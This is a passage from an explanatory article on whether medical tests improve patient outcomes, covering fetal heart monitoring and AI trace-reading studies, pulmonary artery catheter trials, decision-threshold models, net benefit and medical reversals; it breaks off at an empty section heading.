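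*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* objects that the same staff treated both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at reading the traces of women monitored without them. The INFANT researchers had considered this, but they expected the software to be most useful to staff who are naturally poor at recognising patterns and would not improve with practice. Some learning could still have hidden a small benefit, but learning can't explain the preventable cases where staff had already seen the problem.

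### Artificial intelligence

Philip Steer, one of the INFANT investigators, now argues, together with Frasch and colleagues, that the trial tested a style of pattern recognition that has barely changed since the 1970s. They want to use artificial intelligence to detect changes in the heart rate that are too subtle for people to see. They also want doctors to combine the trace with facts about the mother and the labour in a score called the Fetal Reserve Index. This is a plausible case for running trials of these methods, but it doesn't show that they help.

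Programs that read fetal heart traces have had modest results so far. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, a review from August 2026, reports that they usually score between 0.60 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen affected baby as higher risk than a randomly chosen unaffected one. One program scored about 0.68, similar to expert clinicians. Hospitals do not routinely use these programs, according to the review.

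In *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2026) asked 211 clinicians from 23 countries to judge 100 old recordings, half of them from babies whose blood was too acidic at birth (a pH below 7.15). The clinicians were right 54.0% of the time without help, barely better than chance, and 61.4% with a computer's assessment. Sensitivity rose from 49.3% to 61.7%, while specificity changed little, from 58.7% to 61.2%.

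In a real maternity ward, far fewer than half of babies have acidic blood; in INFANT, about 12% of those tested did. At that rate, computer assistance would raise the positive predictive value from about 14% to 18%, so more than four in five alarms would still be false. Acidity is also a surrogate outcome, and most babies with a pH slightly below 7.15 do well.

*Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026) compared an algorithm from the equipment maker GE HealthCare with nurses who labelled the same previously recorded traces. This tests whether the algorithm can replace a nurse's reading, but an algorithm that matched nurses perfectly would also copy their false alarms. The study did not measure whether babies did better.

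### Old trials and high-risk labours

Most of the trials that compared monitoring with listening took place before 1994, and Cochrane rated only two as high quality. Defenders of monitoring can reasonably say that these trials don't represent modern care. Each midwife in the Dublin trial looked after one woman, so she could listen on schedule. On a busy ward a midwife might miss a check, and a continuous recording could then be more useful than it was in Dublin. The newer ST analysis trials and the INFANT trial can't settle this, because every woman in them had continuous monitoring.

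Dakkak and colleagues cite a broader 2021 analysis of 33 trials with 118,863 women, which also found fewer caesareans with listening than with continuous monitoring, and no difference in deaths, acidosis or admissions to intensive care.

In the randomised trials, Cochrane found similar results for high-risk and low-risk women. This counts against a second defence of monitoring, that it helps when the baby is already at high risk. The argument is that serious oxygen shortage is more common in these labours, so an alarming trace is more likely to be right. The Skeptical OB cites a study in which monitoring was associated with fewer seizures only among high-risk women, but that study was observational, not randomised.

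*Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section*, a January 2026 study, found no significant increase in later neurological illness among babies delivered by emergency caesarean after an alarming trace. The benefit is hard to judge without randomisation, because the operations may have rescued these babies in time, or most of the babies may never have been in danger.

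British guidance recommends listening to the fetal heart at intervals for women at low risk and monitoring it continuously for the rest, who make up about 60% of women in labour according to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the INFANT protocol. The evidence supports the advice for low-risk women better than the advice for the others. Dakkak and colleagues say that the older studies of high-risk pregnancies were inconclusive and that current evidence is lacking.

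## Pulmonary artery catheter trials: precise measurements that did not improve care

The pulmonary artery catheter measures pressure and blood flow from inside the heart and the artery that leads to the lungs. Doctors had better reason to trust it than a fetal heart trace, which is only an indirect sign of how a baby is coping. American doctors used about a million catheters a year in the 1990s, but in large randomised trials, patients treated with a catheter survived no more often than patients treated without one.

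### What the catheter measures

Swan and Ganz introduced the pulmonary artery catheter in 1970. *Pulmonary artery catheters for adult patients in intensive care* (Rajaram, Desai and colleagues, 2013), a Cochrane review, describes how it works. A doctor inserts a thin tube into a large vein, usually in the neck or groin. Blood flow carries a small balloon at the tube's tip through the right side of the heart and into the pulmonary artery. The doctor can do this at the bedside without X-ray guidance, and the catheter can stay in place for days.

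On the way, the catheter measures the pressure in the right atrium, the chamber that receives blood from the body. When the doctor inflates the balloon, it blocks a branch of the pulmonary artery, and the tip measures the wedge pressure, which indirectly reflects the pressure in the left side of the heart. A high wedge pressure suggests that blood is backing up into the lungs. The catheter also measures cardiac output (how much blood the heart pumps per minute) and how much oxygen is left in the blood returning from the body.

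Doctors use these numbers to work out why a patient's circulation is failing. A high wedge pressure with low output suggests a weak heart, so doctors might give diuretics to remove fluid, vasodilators to widen the blood vessels or inotropes to make the heart beat harder. If both numbers are low, the patient may need more fluid. The catheter doesn't treat anything, so it can help only if doctors choose better treatments with its measurements than they would without them.

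### Higher death rates among patients with catheters

*Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* reports that in 1987 Gore and colleagues found higher mortality among heart attack patients who had a catheter. They did not adjust for how ill the patients were, but the result led to an editorial calling for a moratorium.

An early attempt at a randomised trial failed because many doctors thought it would be wrong to withhold the catheter. In *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* (1991), the researchers excluded 52 of 148 potentially eligible patients because the doctor in charge considered a catheter ethically necessary, and they randomised only 33. Of the 17 patients assigned to have no catheter, 8 received one anyway.

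Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, studied 5,735 critically ill adults in five American hospitals. They used the patients' records to estimate each person's propensity score, the probability of receiving a catheter in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They then matched patients who received one with patients who had a similar score but did not. Comparing two patients who each had a 40% chance of receiving a catheter, only one of whom did, is fairer than comparing everyone who received a catheter to everyone who didn't.

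The odds of dying within 30 days were 1.24 times as high with a catheter as without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.49). Patients with a catheter also spent longer in intensive care, and their hospital stays cost $49,300 on average, compared with $35,700 for patients without one.

Matching accounts only for recorded differences between patients. A doctor might order a catheter because a patient looks sicker than the chart suggests. Connors and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would have to raise both the risk of death and the chance of having a catheter sixfold to make a helpful catheter look harmful.

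But a much weaker factor could make a useless catheter look harmful. Suppose 60% of the patients with catheters and 30% of the others had some unrecorded sign of decline that doubled their risk of death. The patients with catheters would then die 23% more often even if the catheter did nothing. Connors and colleagues concluded that their findings justified reconsidering a randomised trial.

### The randomised trials

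Three large trials of the pulmonary artery catheter appeared in 2005 and 2006. PAC-Man took place in 65 British intensive care units (Harvey, Harrison and colleagues, *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters*, 2005). ESCAPE enrolled people in hospital with severe heart failure (Binanay, Califf and colleagues, *Evaluation Study of Congestive Heart Failure and Pulmonary Artery Catheterization Effectiveness*, 2005). The Fluid and Catheter Treatment Trial (FACTT) enrolled patients with acute lung injury, and its control group had a central venous catheter, a shorter tube that stops before the heart and provides less information (*Pulmonary-artery versus central venous catheter to guide treatment of acute lung injury*, 2006).

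| | PAC-Man | ESCAPE | FACTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,014 in intensive care | 433 with severe heart failure | 1,000 with acute lung injury |
| Deaths counted | In hospital | Within six months | Within 60 days, before discharge home |
| Died, catheter group | 68% (346 of 506) | 20% (43 of 215) | 27.4% |
| Died, control group | 66% (333 of 507) | 17% (38 of 218) | 26.3% |
| Difference in percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval) | 2.7 (−3 to 8) | 2.6 (−5 to 10) | 1.1 (−4 to 7) |

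(The differences are calculations from the published death rates. ESCAPE's abstract gives the death rates as 10% and 9% because it divides each group's deaths by all 433 patients.)

The main outcome in ESCAPE was the number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over six months. The average was 133 days with the catheter and 135 without it.

In 2003, Sandham and colleagues published the largest trial of the catheter in surgery patients. Zepf's *Use of Pulmonary-Artery Catheters in Surgery Patients* reports that the 997 high-risk patients who had a catheter did no better than those who had standard care. Rajaram and colleagues combined this trial with four smaller ones in which doctors used the catheter to improve patients' circulation before an operation. The risk of death with a catheter was 0.98 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.29), and Sandham's trial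 accounted for 85.5% of the weight in that estimate.

Across the 13 trials in the Cochrane review, with 5,686 patients, the risk ratio was 1.01 (0.95 to 1.08). The review excluded ESCAPE because that trial's patients were not in general intensive care.

The randomised trials contradict the size of the harm that Connors and colleagues found. If 30% of patients die without a catheter, an odds ratio of 1.24 would mean that about 35% die with one, an increase above the upper limit of the Cochrane confidence interval. That interval runs from about 1.5 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 2.4 more, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

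The earlier result probably arose mostly because doctors used catheters in sicker patients. The ESCAPE researchers also tracked 439 heart failure patients who stayed out of the trial because their doctors considered a catheter necessary. These patients had worse kidney function and slightly lower blood pressure than the trial patients, and more of them were on inotropes (35% versus 15%).

### Did doctors lack a treatment to match the numbers?

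The Bottom Line's *PAC-MAN*, a summary for intensive care doctors, notes that the PAC-Man trial enrolled only patients whose doctors thought they should have a catheter. Doctors decided for themselves how to respond to the readings, so two doctors could have treated the same reading differently. Some hospitals also allowed other devices for measuring cardiac output in the control group, which might have hidden part of any benefit from the catheter.

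ESCAPE set targets of 15 mmHg for wedge pressure and 8 mmHg for right atrial pressure, but did not specify which drugs to use. The catheter clearly affected treatment, because 37% of patients in the catheter group received vasodilators, compared with 19% of the others. The catheter group's average wedge pressure fell towards the target, from 25 to 17 mmHg in about two days, but these patients lived no longer than the others.

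Doctors in FACTT followed an explicit protocol, so the lack of an agreed treatment does not fully explain the trial's result. The researchers also randomly assigned the same patients to receive more or less fluid. *Comparison of two fluid-management strategies in acute lung injury* (2006) reports that restricting fluid improved lung function and shortened time on a ventilator, although it did not significantly reduce deaths. Fluid treatment therefore affected recovery, but the extra measurements from the longer catheter did not improve survival.

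Treatment in FACTT began an average of 25 hours after diagnosis, which defenders of the catheter can argue was too late. The trial can't show whether earlier use would work better.

### Misread numbers and poor targets

Many doctors did not understand the readings well. In a 1990 study cited by Rajaram and colleagues, Iberti and colleagues tested doctors in the United States and Canada on the catheter and its use. Scores averaged 67% and ranged from 19% to 100%. The pilot trial *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* notes that researchers have also questioned the accuracy of the catheter's usual method of measuring blood flow.

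Misreading is a less convincing explanation for ESCAPE's result. The researchers chose 26 hospitals experienced in treating advanced heart failure, trained the staff at the start and had them read pressures from paper tracings. Binanay and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been skilled enough to judge the pressures by examining the patient, for example by looking at the neck veins. Symptoms and swelling improved about equally in both groups. A less experienced doctor might learn more from a catheter but would also be more likely to misuse it.

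Doctors may also have been aiming for the wrong numbers. Survivors of critical illness often have high blood flow and oxygen delivery, so some doctors tried to raise these measures above normal in all patients. *The Evolving Concepts of Haemodynamic Support* describes a trial of 100 patients by Hayes and colleagues, in which 54% of those treated this way died, compared with 34% of the control group. High oxygen delivery was probably a sign that a patient was strong enough to recover, and raising it with drugs did not make patients stronger. Binanay and colleagues raise the same doubt about wedge pressure. Patients who leave hospital with a low pressure tend to do better, but nobody knows whether lowering it causes the improvement.

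Results in surgery are more encouraging. Rajaram and colleagues cite two reviews, each with about 5,000 patients, which found substantially fewer deaths when doctors adjusted the circulation according to a plan around the time of an operation. But the plans included other treatments, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the catheter. Sandham's trial, which also combined the catheter with treatment goals, found no benefit.

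### Complications and quality of life

The catheter caused complications, but they were not common or serious enough to cancel a large benefit. In PAC-Man, 46 of 486 insertions caused a complication, and none was fatal. In Sandham's trial, 8 of the 997 patients with catheters had a blood clot in the lungs, compared with none in standard care. In ESCAPE, 22% of the catheter group and 11% of the control group had at least one adverse event in hospital. Doctors blamed the catheter directly for problems in nine of the catheter patients, including infections, bleeding and knotted catheters.

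Some of the ESCAPE results favoured the catheter. The researchers asked patients how many of their next 24 months they would give up to feel better, and the average answer at the start was nine. After six months, it had fallen by 6.2 months in the catheter group and 0.9 in the control group. This might be a real benefit, since people with severe heart failure often care as much about how they feel as about how long they live. But the patients knew which group they were in, many answers were missing, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers modelled the missing data.

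Rajaram and colleagues also report an argument that survival is the wrong test for any monitor, because outcomes depend on how doctors interpret the data and what they do next. A trial can't separate the catheter from the treatment that follows it, but a patient experiences both together and accepts the catheter's risks in the hope of a better outcome. If better treatment protocols would make the catheter useful, researchers can test the two together.

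### Implanted pressure sensors

Trials of implanted sensors have done roughly that. A doctor places a small sensor permanently in the pulmonary artery of someone with chronic heart failure, and the patient sends readings to the clinic from home. Staff adjust diuretics and other drugs when the pressure moves outside a target range.

The results are mixed. In the CHAMPION trial, patients whose doctors used the readings had fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. In the larger GUIDE-HF trial, using the readings did not significantly reduce the main outcome, a combination of deaths, admissions and urgent visits, although the results from before the COVID-19 pandemic were more favourable. In MONITOR-HF, a Dutch trial, patients with sensors had better quality of life and fewer admissions, but everyone knew who had a sensor, which could have influenced both. None of the three trials showed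 by itself that the sensors prevent deaths.

If the reduction in admissions is real, timing is a plausible reason. A sensor can alert a clinic to rising pressure weeks before a patient's next appointment, whereas experienced doctors were already examining the ESCAPE patients in hospital.

### Cardiac surgery and cardiogenic shock

Doctors now use the catheter much less in general intensive care, but it is still common in heart surgery, where evidence from large randomised trials is lacking. Observational studies there disagree. *Year in Review 2025* describes a Korean study of 61,405 patients in which the odds of dying within a year were 19% lower with a catheter. *Pulmonary artery catheter use and in-hospital outcomes in cardiac surgery* combined seven studies with 25,853 patients and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 57% higher with a catheter. These studies differ in their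 patients and follow-up, but such a wide disagreement suggests that how doctors choose patients for catheters affects the results.

The main dispute today is about cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too weak to supply the body's organs. ESCAPE did not study these patients. *Characteristics of pulmonary artery catheter use in multicenter ICUs in Japan* reports that some observational studies have linked the catheter to mortality in cardiogenic shock, and *Year in Review 2025* mentions a recent one that found some benefit. The American College of Cardiology's *Cardiogenic Shock and Mechanical Circulatory Support* reports that the college's 2025 consensus statement, issued without waiting for a trial, endorses invasive monitoring to guide decisions about stronger treatment.

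There is a reasonable case for the catheter here, because its readings could help doctors who have to choose quickly between drugs and mechanical pumps that carry serious risks. But the observational evidence could be biased in the catheter's favour. Some patients die before anyone can insert one, and hospitals that often use catheters may also have more experienced shock teams.

The Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock Trial (PACCS) is designed to test this in patients whose chronic or newly diagnosed heart failure has suddenly worsened. Half will have a catheter within six hours of randomisation, and the rest will have one only after 48 hours or not at all. TrialX's *Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock Trial* listed it as recruiting in May 2026. The main outcome is death in hospital, and the researchers plan to enrol between 400 and 800 patients, depending on an interim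 analysis of the first 200. If 30% of patients die with standard care, a trial of 400 could reliably detect a fall to about 18%, and a trial of 800 a fall to about 21%. Either fall would be far larger than any benefit consistent with the earlier trials in general intensive care.

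## Decision models: where the path from test to outcome breaks

The pulmonary artery catheter trials did not settle why the catheter failed to help patients. A decision model divides the path from test to outcome into steps, then uses probabilities and a value for each outcome to estimate what the test will achieve. It can help find the step that limits the benefit, but it can't replace a trial.

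### The chain, step by step

The test-treatment chain loses some people at each step, so even a good test may prevent few deaths. Imagine a population in which 100 people will die of a disease unless screening saves them. The rates in this table are invented, but most of them are generous:

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes the test | 80% | 80 |
| The test detects the disease and someone reads the result correctly | 80% | 64 |
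| The doctor believes the result and confirms the diagnosis | 90% | 58 |
| The doctor and patient choose treatment | 90% | 52 |
| Treatment starts in time | 90% | 47 |
| Early treatment prevents a death that later treatment would not have | 20% | 9 |

Screening prevents 9 of the 100 deaths. An accuracy study measures only the second step, whether the test detects the disease. Perfect sensitivity at that step would raise the number of deaths prevented to 12, while a treatment that saved 40% of patients at the last step would raise it to 19.

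In a real programme the steps also affect each other. Screening is more likely to find slow-growing disease, so the people who get through the second step may have the least to gain from the last one. Multiplying average rates would then overstate the benefit.

*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) used a large collection of published trials to work out how tests affect patients. In one trial, doctors who examined the bladder under fluorescent light found and treated more early tumours than doctors who used white light alone, and as a result fewer of their patients' cancers came back.

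In another trial, PET scans correctly identified lung cancer patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to cure. Surgeons still performed just as many chest operations, because they preferred to confirm the scan findings with their usual surgery. The researchers could explain this because they had recorded the surgeons' decisions as well as the patients' outcomes.

Faster results help only if doctors act on them. A rapid genetic test for the cause of chest infections did not speed up treatment, because doctors waited for the slower bacterial results anyway. But when a rapid test showed doctors, about 2.8 days sooner, which antibiotics would work against pneumonia, patients had fewer days of fever and spent less time on a ventilator.

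Tests can also help or harm patients without changing treatment. Patients with back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and worse health than patients who only saw a doctor. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that the X-rays revealed harmless abnormalities, which convinced patients that something was wrong. By contrast, patients with chest pain felt healthier when they were diagnosed in a specialist unit rather than an emergency department, although their treatment and rate of heart problems were the same.

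The screening and monitoring tests in the earlier trials and population studies seem to have failed at different links:

| Test | Link that probably failed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound for thyroid cancer | Benefit of early treatment | Most of the extra tumours were harmless |
| Urine test for neuroblastoma | Detection | It missed most of the lethal tumours |
| Chest X-ray for lung cancer | Detection | It found too few dangerous tumours in time |
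| Low-dose CT for lung cancer | None | |
| CA125 strategy for ovarian cancer | Benefit of early treatment | Earlier diagnosis rarely changed the outcome |
| Galleri | Not yet known | |
| PSA | None | The benefit is small and overtreatment is common |
| Continuous fetal heart monitoring | Belief | Most alarming traces come from babies who are coping |
| Computer alerts for fetal heart traces | Decision | Staff often saw the problem but managed it badly |
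| Pulmonary artery catheter | Benefit of treatment | Acting on the readings did not improve survival |

### The action threshold

A doctor can believe a test result and still be right not to act on it. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. *B* is how much better off a person with the disease is with treatment than without it, and *H* is how much worse off treatment leaves a person who doesn't have the disease. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

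$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If *H* is 1 and *B* is 9, the action threshold is 10%. A doctor who uses that threshold is willing to treat up to nine people who don't need treatment for every one who does.

Few doctors calculate *H* and *B*, but their decisions imply a ratio between them. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, an introduction to probability for doctors, describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many doctors say they would give such a patient blood thinners if the chance of a clot were as low as 5% to 10%. They therefore value the benefit of treating a clot at 9 to 19 times the harm of treating someone without one.

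The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more common that result is among people with the disease than among people without it. To update a probability, the doctor converts it to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. If 2% of patients have the disease, the odds are 2 to 98. A result with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 8 to 98, a probability of about 7.5%. That is nearly four times the original risk but still below the 10% threshold, so the doctor should do what they would have done without the test. A ratio of 10 gives odds of 20 to 98, a probability of about 17%, so the doctor should treat.

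A test may also be useless when the disease is already very likely. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a man with typical angina, who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the chance to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would treat him either way.

The threshold depends on the patient's values as well as the treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment. For a patient who minds them twice as much as the one in the example above, *H* becomes 2 and the threshold rises to 18%. The result that raised the probability to 17% would justify treating the first patient but not this one.

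The formula can also mislead if a doctor is unclear about what *p* measures. Some treatments aim to prevent an event that also defines the disease, such as a repeat blood clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that using the original formula here would count the clot twice, once as the disease and once as its harm. They instead treat the patient's underlying condition as certain and calculate how high the risk of the event must be:

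$$\text{risk without treatment} > \frac{\text{risk of harm from treatment}}{\text{relative reduction in the event}}$$

If a treatment halves the risk of an event but causes an equally bad harm in 2% of patients, it is worth giving only to people whose risk of the event is above 4%. The same reasoning applies to a cancer found by screening. A biopsy may make the diagnosis certain, but treatment can still be a mistake if the cancer has only a 1% chance of ever harming the patient.

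Doctors have not used the threshold model much, partly because the thresholds it produces often look implausible compared with what they do in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues think misuse of the formula explains some of the gap. Another explanation is that people don't simply weigh expected gains against expected losses. For example, a doctor might treat a patient at a very low probability of disease to avoid regretting a missed case.

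### What a result is worth

The value of information is the expected value of the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected value of the best action without it. Two hypothetical tests each detect 80% of cases. The first wrongly flags 20% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. The second wrongly flags 8%, so its ratio is 10. Doctors use each test on 10,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease, and *H* and *B* are again 1 and 9.

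| | Likelihood ratio 4 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Healthy people flagged | 1,960 | 784 |
| Value of treating everyone flagged | −520 | +656 |
| Value of treating nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Value of treating all 10,000 | −8,000 | −8,000 |
| Value of information | 0 | 656 |

Without a test, the best policy is to treat nobody. The first test can't improve on that policy, so its information is worth nothing, even though it detects the same number of cases as the second test.

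Either test could be useful for other patients. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. With the values used here, and ignoring any harm from the test itself, the first test is useful when the probability of disease is between about 2.7% and 31%, and the second when it is between about 1.1% and 34%. Many screening programmes look for diseases with a prevalence well below 1%, so they need a far more specific test or a much larger benefit from treatment.

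The value of information was zero for the weaker test, not negative, and this is true in general. If *r* stands for the possible results, *a* for the possible actions and *V* for the value of an action, then

$$\sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[V(a)\mid r] \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_r P(r)\,E[V(a)\mid r]$$

The left side is the expected value of choosing an action after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected value of choosing one action in advance. A person who sees the result can ignore it and take the action they would have chosen in advance, so they can't expect to do worse. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best after every possible result.

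The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931.

### How real tests do harm

Good's theorem is the best argument for the common belief that more information can't hurt. It assumes that the test is free and that its user responds to the result in the best possible way, and medical tests often meet neither condition.

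Tests cost money and take time, and some injure people. The better test in the example gained 656 units across 10,000 people, or about 0.066 per person. It would not be worth using if the test itself harmed each person more than about a fifteenth as much as an unnecessary treatment would.

People also act on results they should ignore. If doctors treated everyone flagged by the weaker test, they would do 520 units more harm than if they had no test. The mistake is easy to make because a positive result does raise the patient's estimated risk, and doing nothing can feel negligent. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues report that doctors often order further tests to reassure patients or to protect themselves against malpractice claims.

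Even a rational doctor can do harm if their estimates are wrong, because the theorem covers only what the doctor expects to happen. Suppose half of the disease that the better test finds is harmless, and treating it does as much damage as treating a healthy person. The average benefit of treating a true case falls from 9 to 4, and the action threshold rises from 10% to 20%. A positive result means a 17% chance of disease, which no longer justifies treatment. A doctor who didn't know about the overdiagnosis would expect a gain of 656 units from treating everyone flagged, but would cause a loss of 144.

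### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a way to apply the action threshold to data from an accuracy study. The method calculates a test's net benefit, which is the share of people it correctly flags minus a penalty for the people it wrongly flags. The penalty depends on the threshold *t*:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

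At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive, the same ratio as *H* to *B* above.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give an example with 100 men who have a raised PSA, of whom 25 have high-grade prostate cancer. Doctors could do a biopsy on all of them, or only on the 72 who test positive for a new marker, 22 of whom have high-grade cancer. The marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers. If the doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, the threshold is 10%:

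- Biopsy for everyone: 25% − (75% × 1/9) = 16.7%
- Biopsy only if the marker is positive: 22% − (50% × 1/9) = 16.4%

Biopsying everyone is slightly better if a doctor's threshold for biopsy is below a cancer risk of about 11%, where the two policies are equally good. At a threshold of 20%, an unnecessary biopsy counts as a quarter of a cancer found, and using the marker has a net benefit of 9.5%, compared with 6.3% for biopsying everyone. A doctor could not have chosen between the policies from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

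Choosing a threshold takes judgement, so researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a urologist might start the range at about 5%, because a biopsy carries an infection risk of around 4% and the chance of high-grade cancer should be higher than that. The range might end at about 20%, because few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were greater. Researchers can also subtract a penalty for the test itself. If they would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one high-grade cancer, even if the scans were perfectly accurate, the penalty is 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points.

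Net benefit is clearly better than sensitivity and specificity for choosing between tests, but it is too high if finding a case helps the patient less than the threshold implies. In UKCTOCS, the blood-test strategy correctly led to surgery for about 6 women in every 10,000 screens and wrongly for about 15. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is about 4 per 10,000, better than operating on nobody, yet the trial found no significant reduction in deaths. Vickers and colleagues also note that the method relies on doctors and patients keeping to their chosen threshold, but an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the risk is low.

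### When accuracy evidence is enough

Some new tests do not need a trial. If a scan is as accurate as an invasive test that doctors already use, it will find the same patients and lead to the same treatment without the risks of the procedure. A study comparing the two tests' accuracy provides most of the evidence a doctor needs.

*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* extends this reasoning to tests that are more accurate than existing ones. If a new test wrongly flags fewer healthy people and misses no more cases, it will spare some of them a treatment. Researchers then need only the accuracy study and evidence that the treatment can cause harm.

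A more sensitive test is harder to judge because it finds additional cases, as breast MRI does when added to conventional imaging. The treatment trials enrolled patients whose disease the older tests had found, and treatment may not help patients found only by the new test as much. Staub, Lord and colleagues, in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, give the example of blood clots in the lungs. CT can find milder cases than the older method, and for those patients the bleeding caused by treatment might outweigh the benefit. Researchers must either show that treatment works as well in the additional cases or run a trial.

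The choice of what counts as a case also matters. Lord, Staub and colleagues (2011) argue in *Target practice* that accuracy studies should use clinically relevant target conditions. For example, if a study of prostate tests counted only high-grade cancers as cases, a test would not score better for finding the low-grade cancers that doctors can usually leave untreated.

Screening people who would otherwise have no test almost always finds additional cases, which doctors would not have found until they caused symptoms. Trials in patients with symptoms can't show how much patients gain by starting treatment earlier. A new test is easier to assess when it replaces part of a screening programme that already works. If trials have shown that a programme saves lives, a replacement test that finds the same dangerous cancers with fewer false alarms probably doesn't need another 20-year trial.

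### Trials or linked evidence

Researchers who can't run a trial of a test often use linked evidence. They take the test's accuracy from one study, its effect on doctors' decisions from another and the effect of treatment from a third, then combine them in a model. Researchers rarely run randomised trials of tests, and *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* argues that doctors and patients may be seriously misled without them. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues accept either trials or decision models, as long as researchers identify every way the test could affect patients.

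Linked evidence is weak mainly because each link needs its own proof. CMS, which runs the US government's Medicare insurance, warns its advisers that better technical performance does not guarantee better diagnosis. For example, MRI scans have higher resolution than most CT scans, but CT is better at detecting some abnormalities. Proof that a test changes treatment is not enough either, so *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* recommends specifying in advance which treatment changes should benefit patients, instead of counting every change.

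Linked evidence has a poor record in cancer screening. Deaths in UKCTOCS fell by less than the change in stage at diagnosis implied, though the shortfall may have been due to chance. NHS-Galleri did not produce the fall in late-stage cancers that simulations had projected.

Trials are susceptible to bias too, according to a review of their quality, *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*. Doctors usually know which test a patient had, and this can affect the rest of the patient's care. A negative result is also hard to interpret unless the researchers record what happened at each step, as they did in the PET trial.

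The most serious practical objection to trials of tests is the number of patients they need. Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of death from 30% to 20%. A trial of the treatment could reliably detect that with about 300 patients in each group. But if a new test leads to the treatment for only 5% of patients, and everyone else's care stays the same, the overall death rate falls from 30% to 29.5%. A trial of the test would need about 130,000 patients in each group to detect that difference.

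A trial of this size is usually worth running for a new kind of screening, because the benefit of earlier treatment is the least certain step and a mistake would affect millions of healthy people. Requiring a trial for every improvement to an existing test would be unreasonable, because better versions would replace many of the tests before their trials finished. For these improvements, linked evidence is usually good enough if the new test finds the same kind of disease as the old one.

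*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a kind of trial that needs fewer patients. Researchers give every patient both tests and randomise only those whose results disagree, since the others would have the same treatment either way. In the example above, they would need to test about 12,000 patients to find 600 whose results differ, instead of enrolling 260,000. This design can't measure the harm or delay that either test causes, because every patient has both. It also doesn't suit a comparison between screening and no screening, since researchers would have to test everyone and then withhold some of the positive results from the people tested.

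## Studies of practice: how medicine abandons tests that do not help

Doctors may keep using a test after a trial shows that it doesn't help patients. American hospitals continuously monitored more women during labour after trials had found that the practice led to more caesareans without clearly preventing deaths.

A medical reversal occurs when stronger evidence shows that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. De-adoption means abandoning a practice after research has shown that it does not help. One good trial can produce a reversal, but de-adoption may require thousands of doctors, nurses and managers to change what they do every day.

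### Counting reversals

Two teams have counted medical reversals by reading through journals. Prasad and colleagues (2013) covered ten years of a single journal, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019, *eLife*) covered three journals. Both teams looked for studies that tested practices already in use and found many that contradicted the practice.

The share of these studies that end in a reversal can't tell us what share of medical practices don't work, because researchers don't choose which practices to test at random. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. If researchers mostly test the ones they already doubt, they might test 50 practices in separate trials and find that 25 don't work. Half of the trials would then end in a reversal, even though only a tenth of all the practices are useless.

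The error could also go the other way. Practices that doctors trust completely may never be tested in a trial. This nearly happened with the pulmonary artery catheter, because doctors thought it wrong to withhold it from patients. Journals may prefer surprising results, and a trial that finds no benefit may have been too small to detect one. The audits are therefore good evidence that established practices can fail, but weak evidence of how often they do. They also don't measure whether doctors stopped using the practices that failed.

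### What happened to each test

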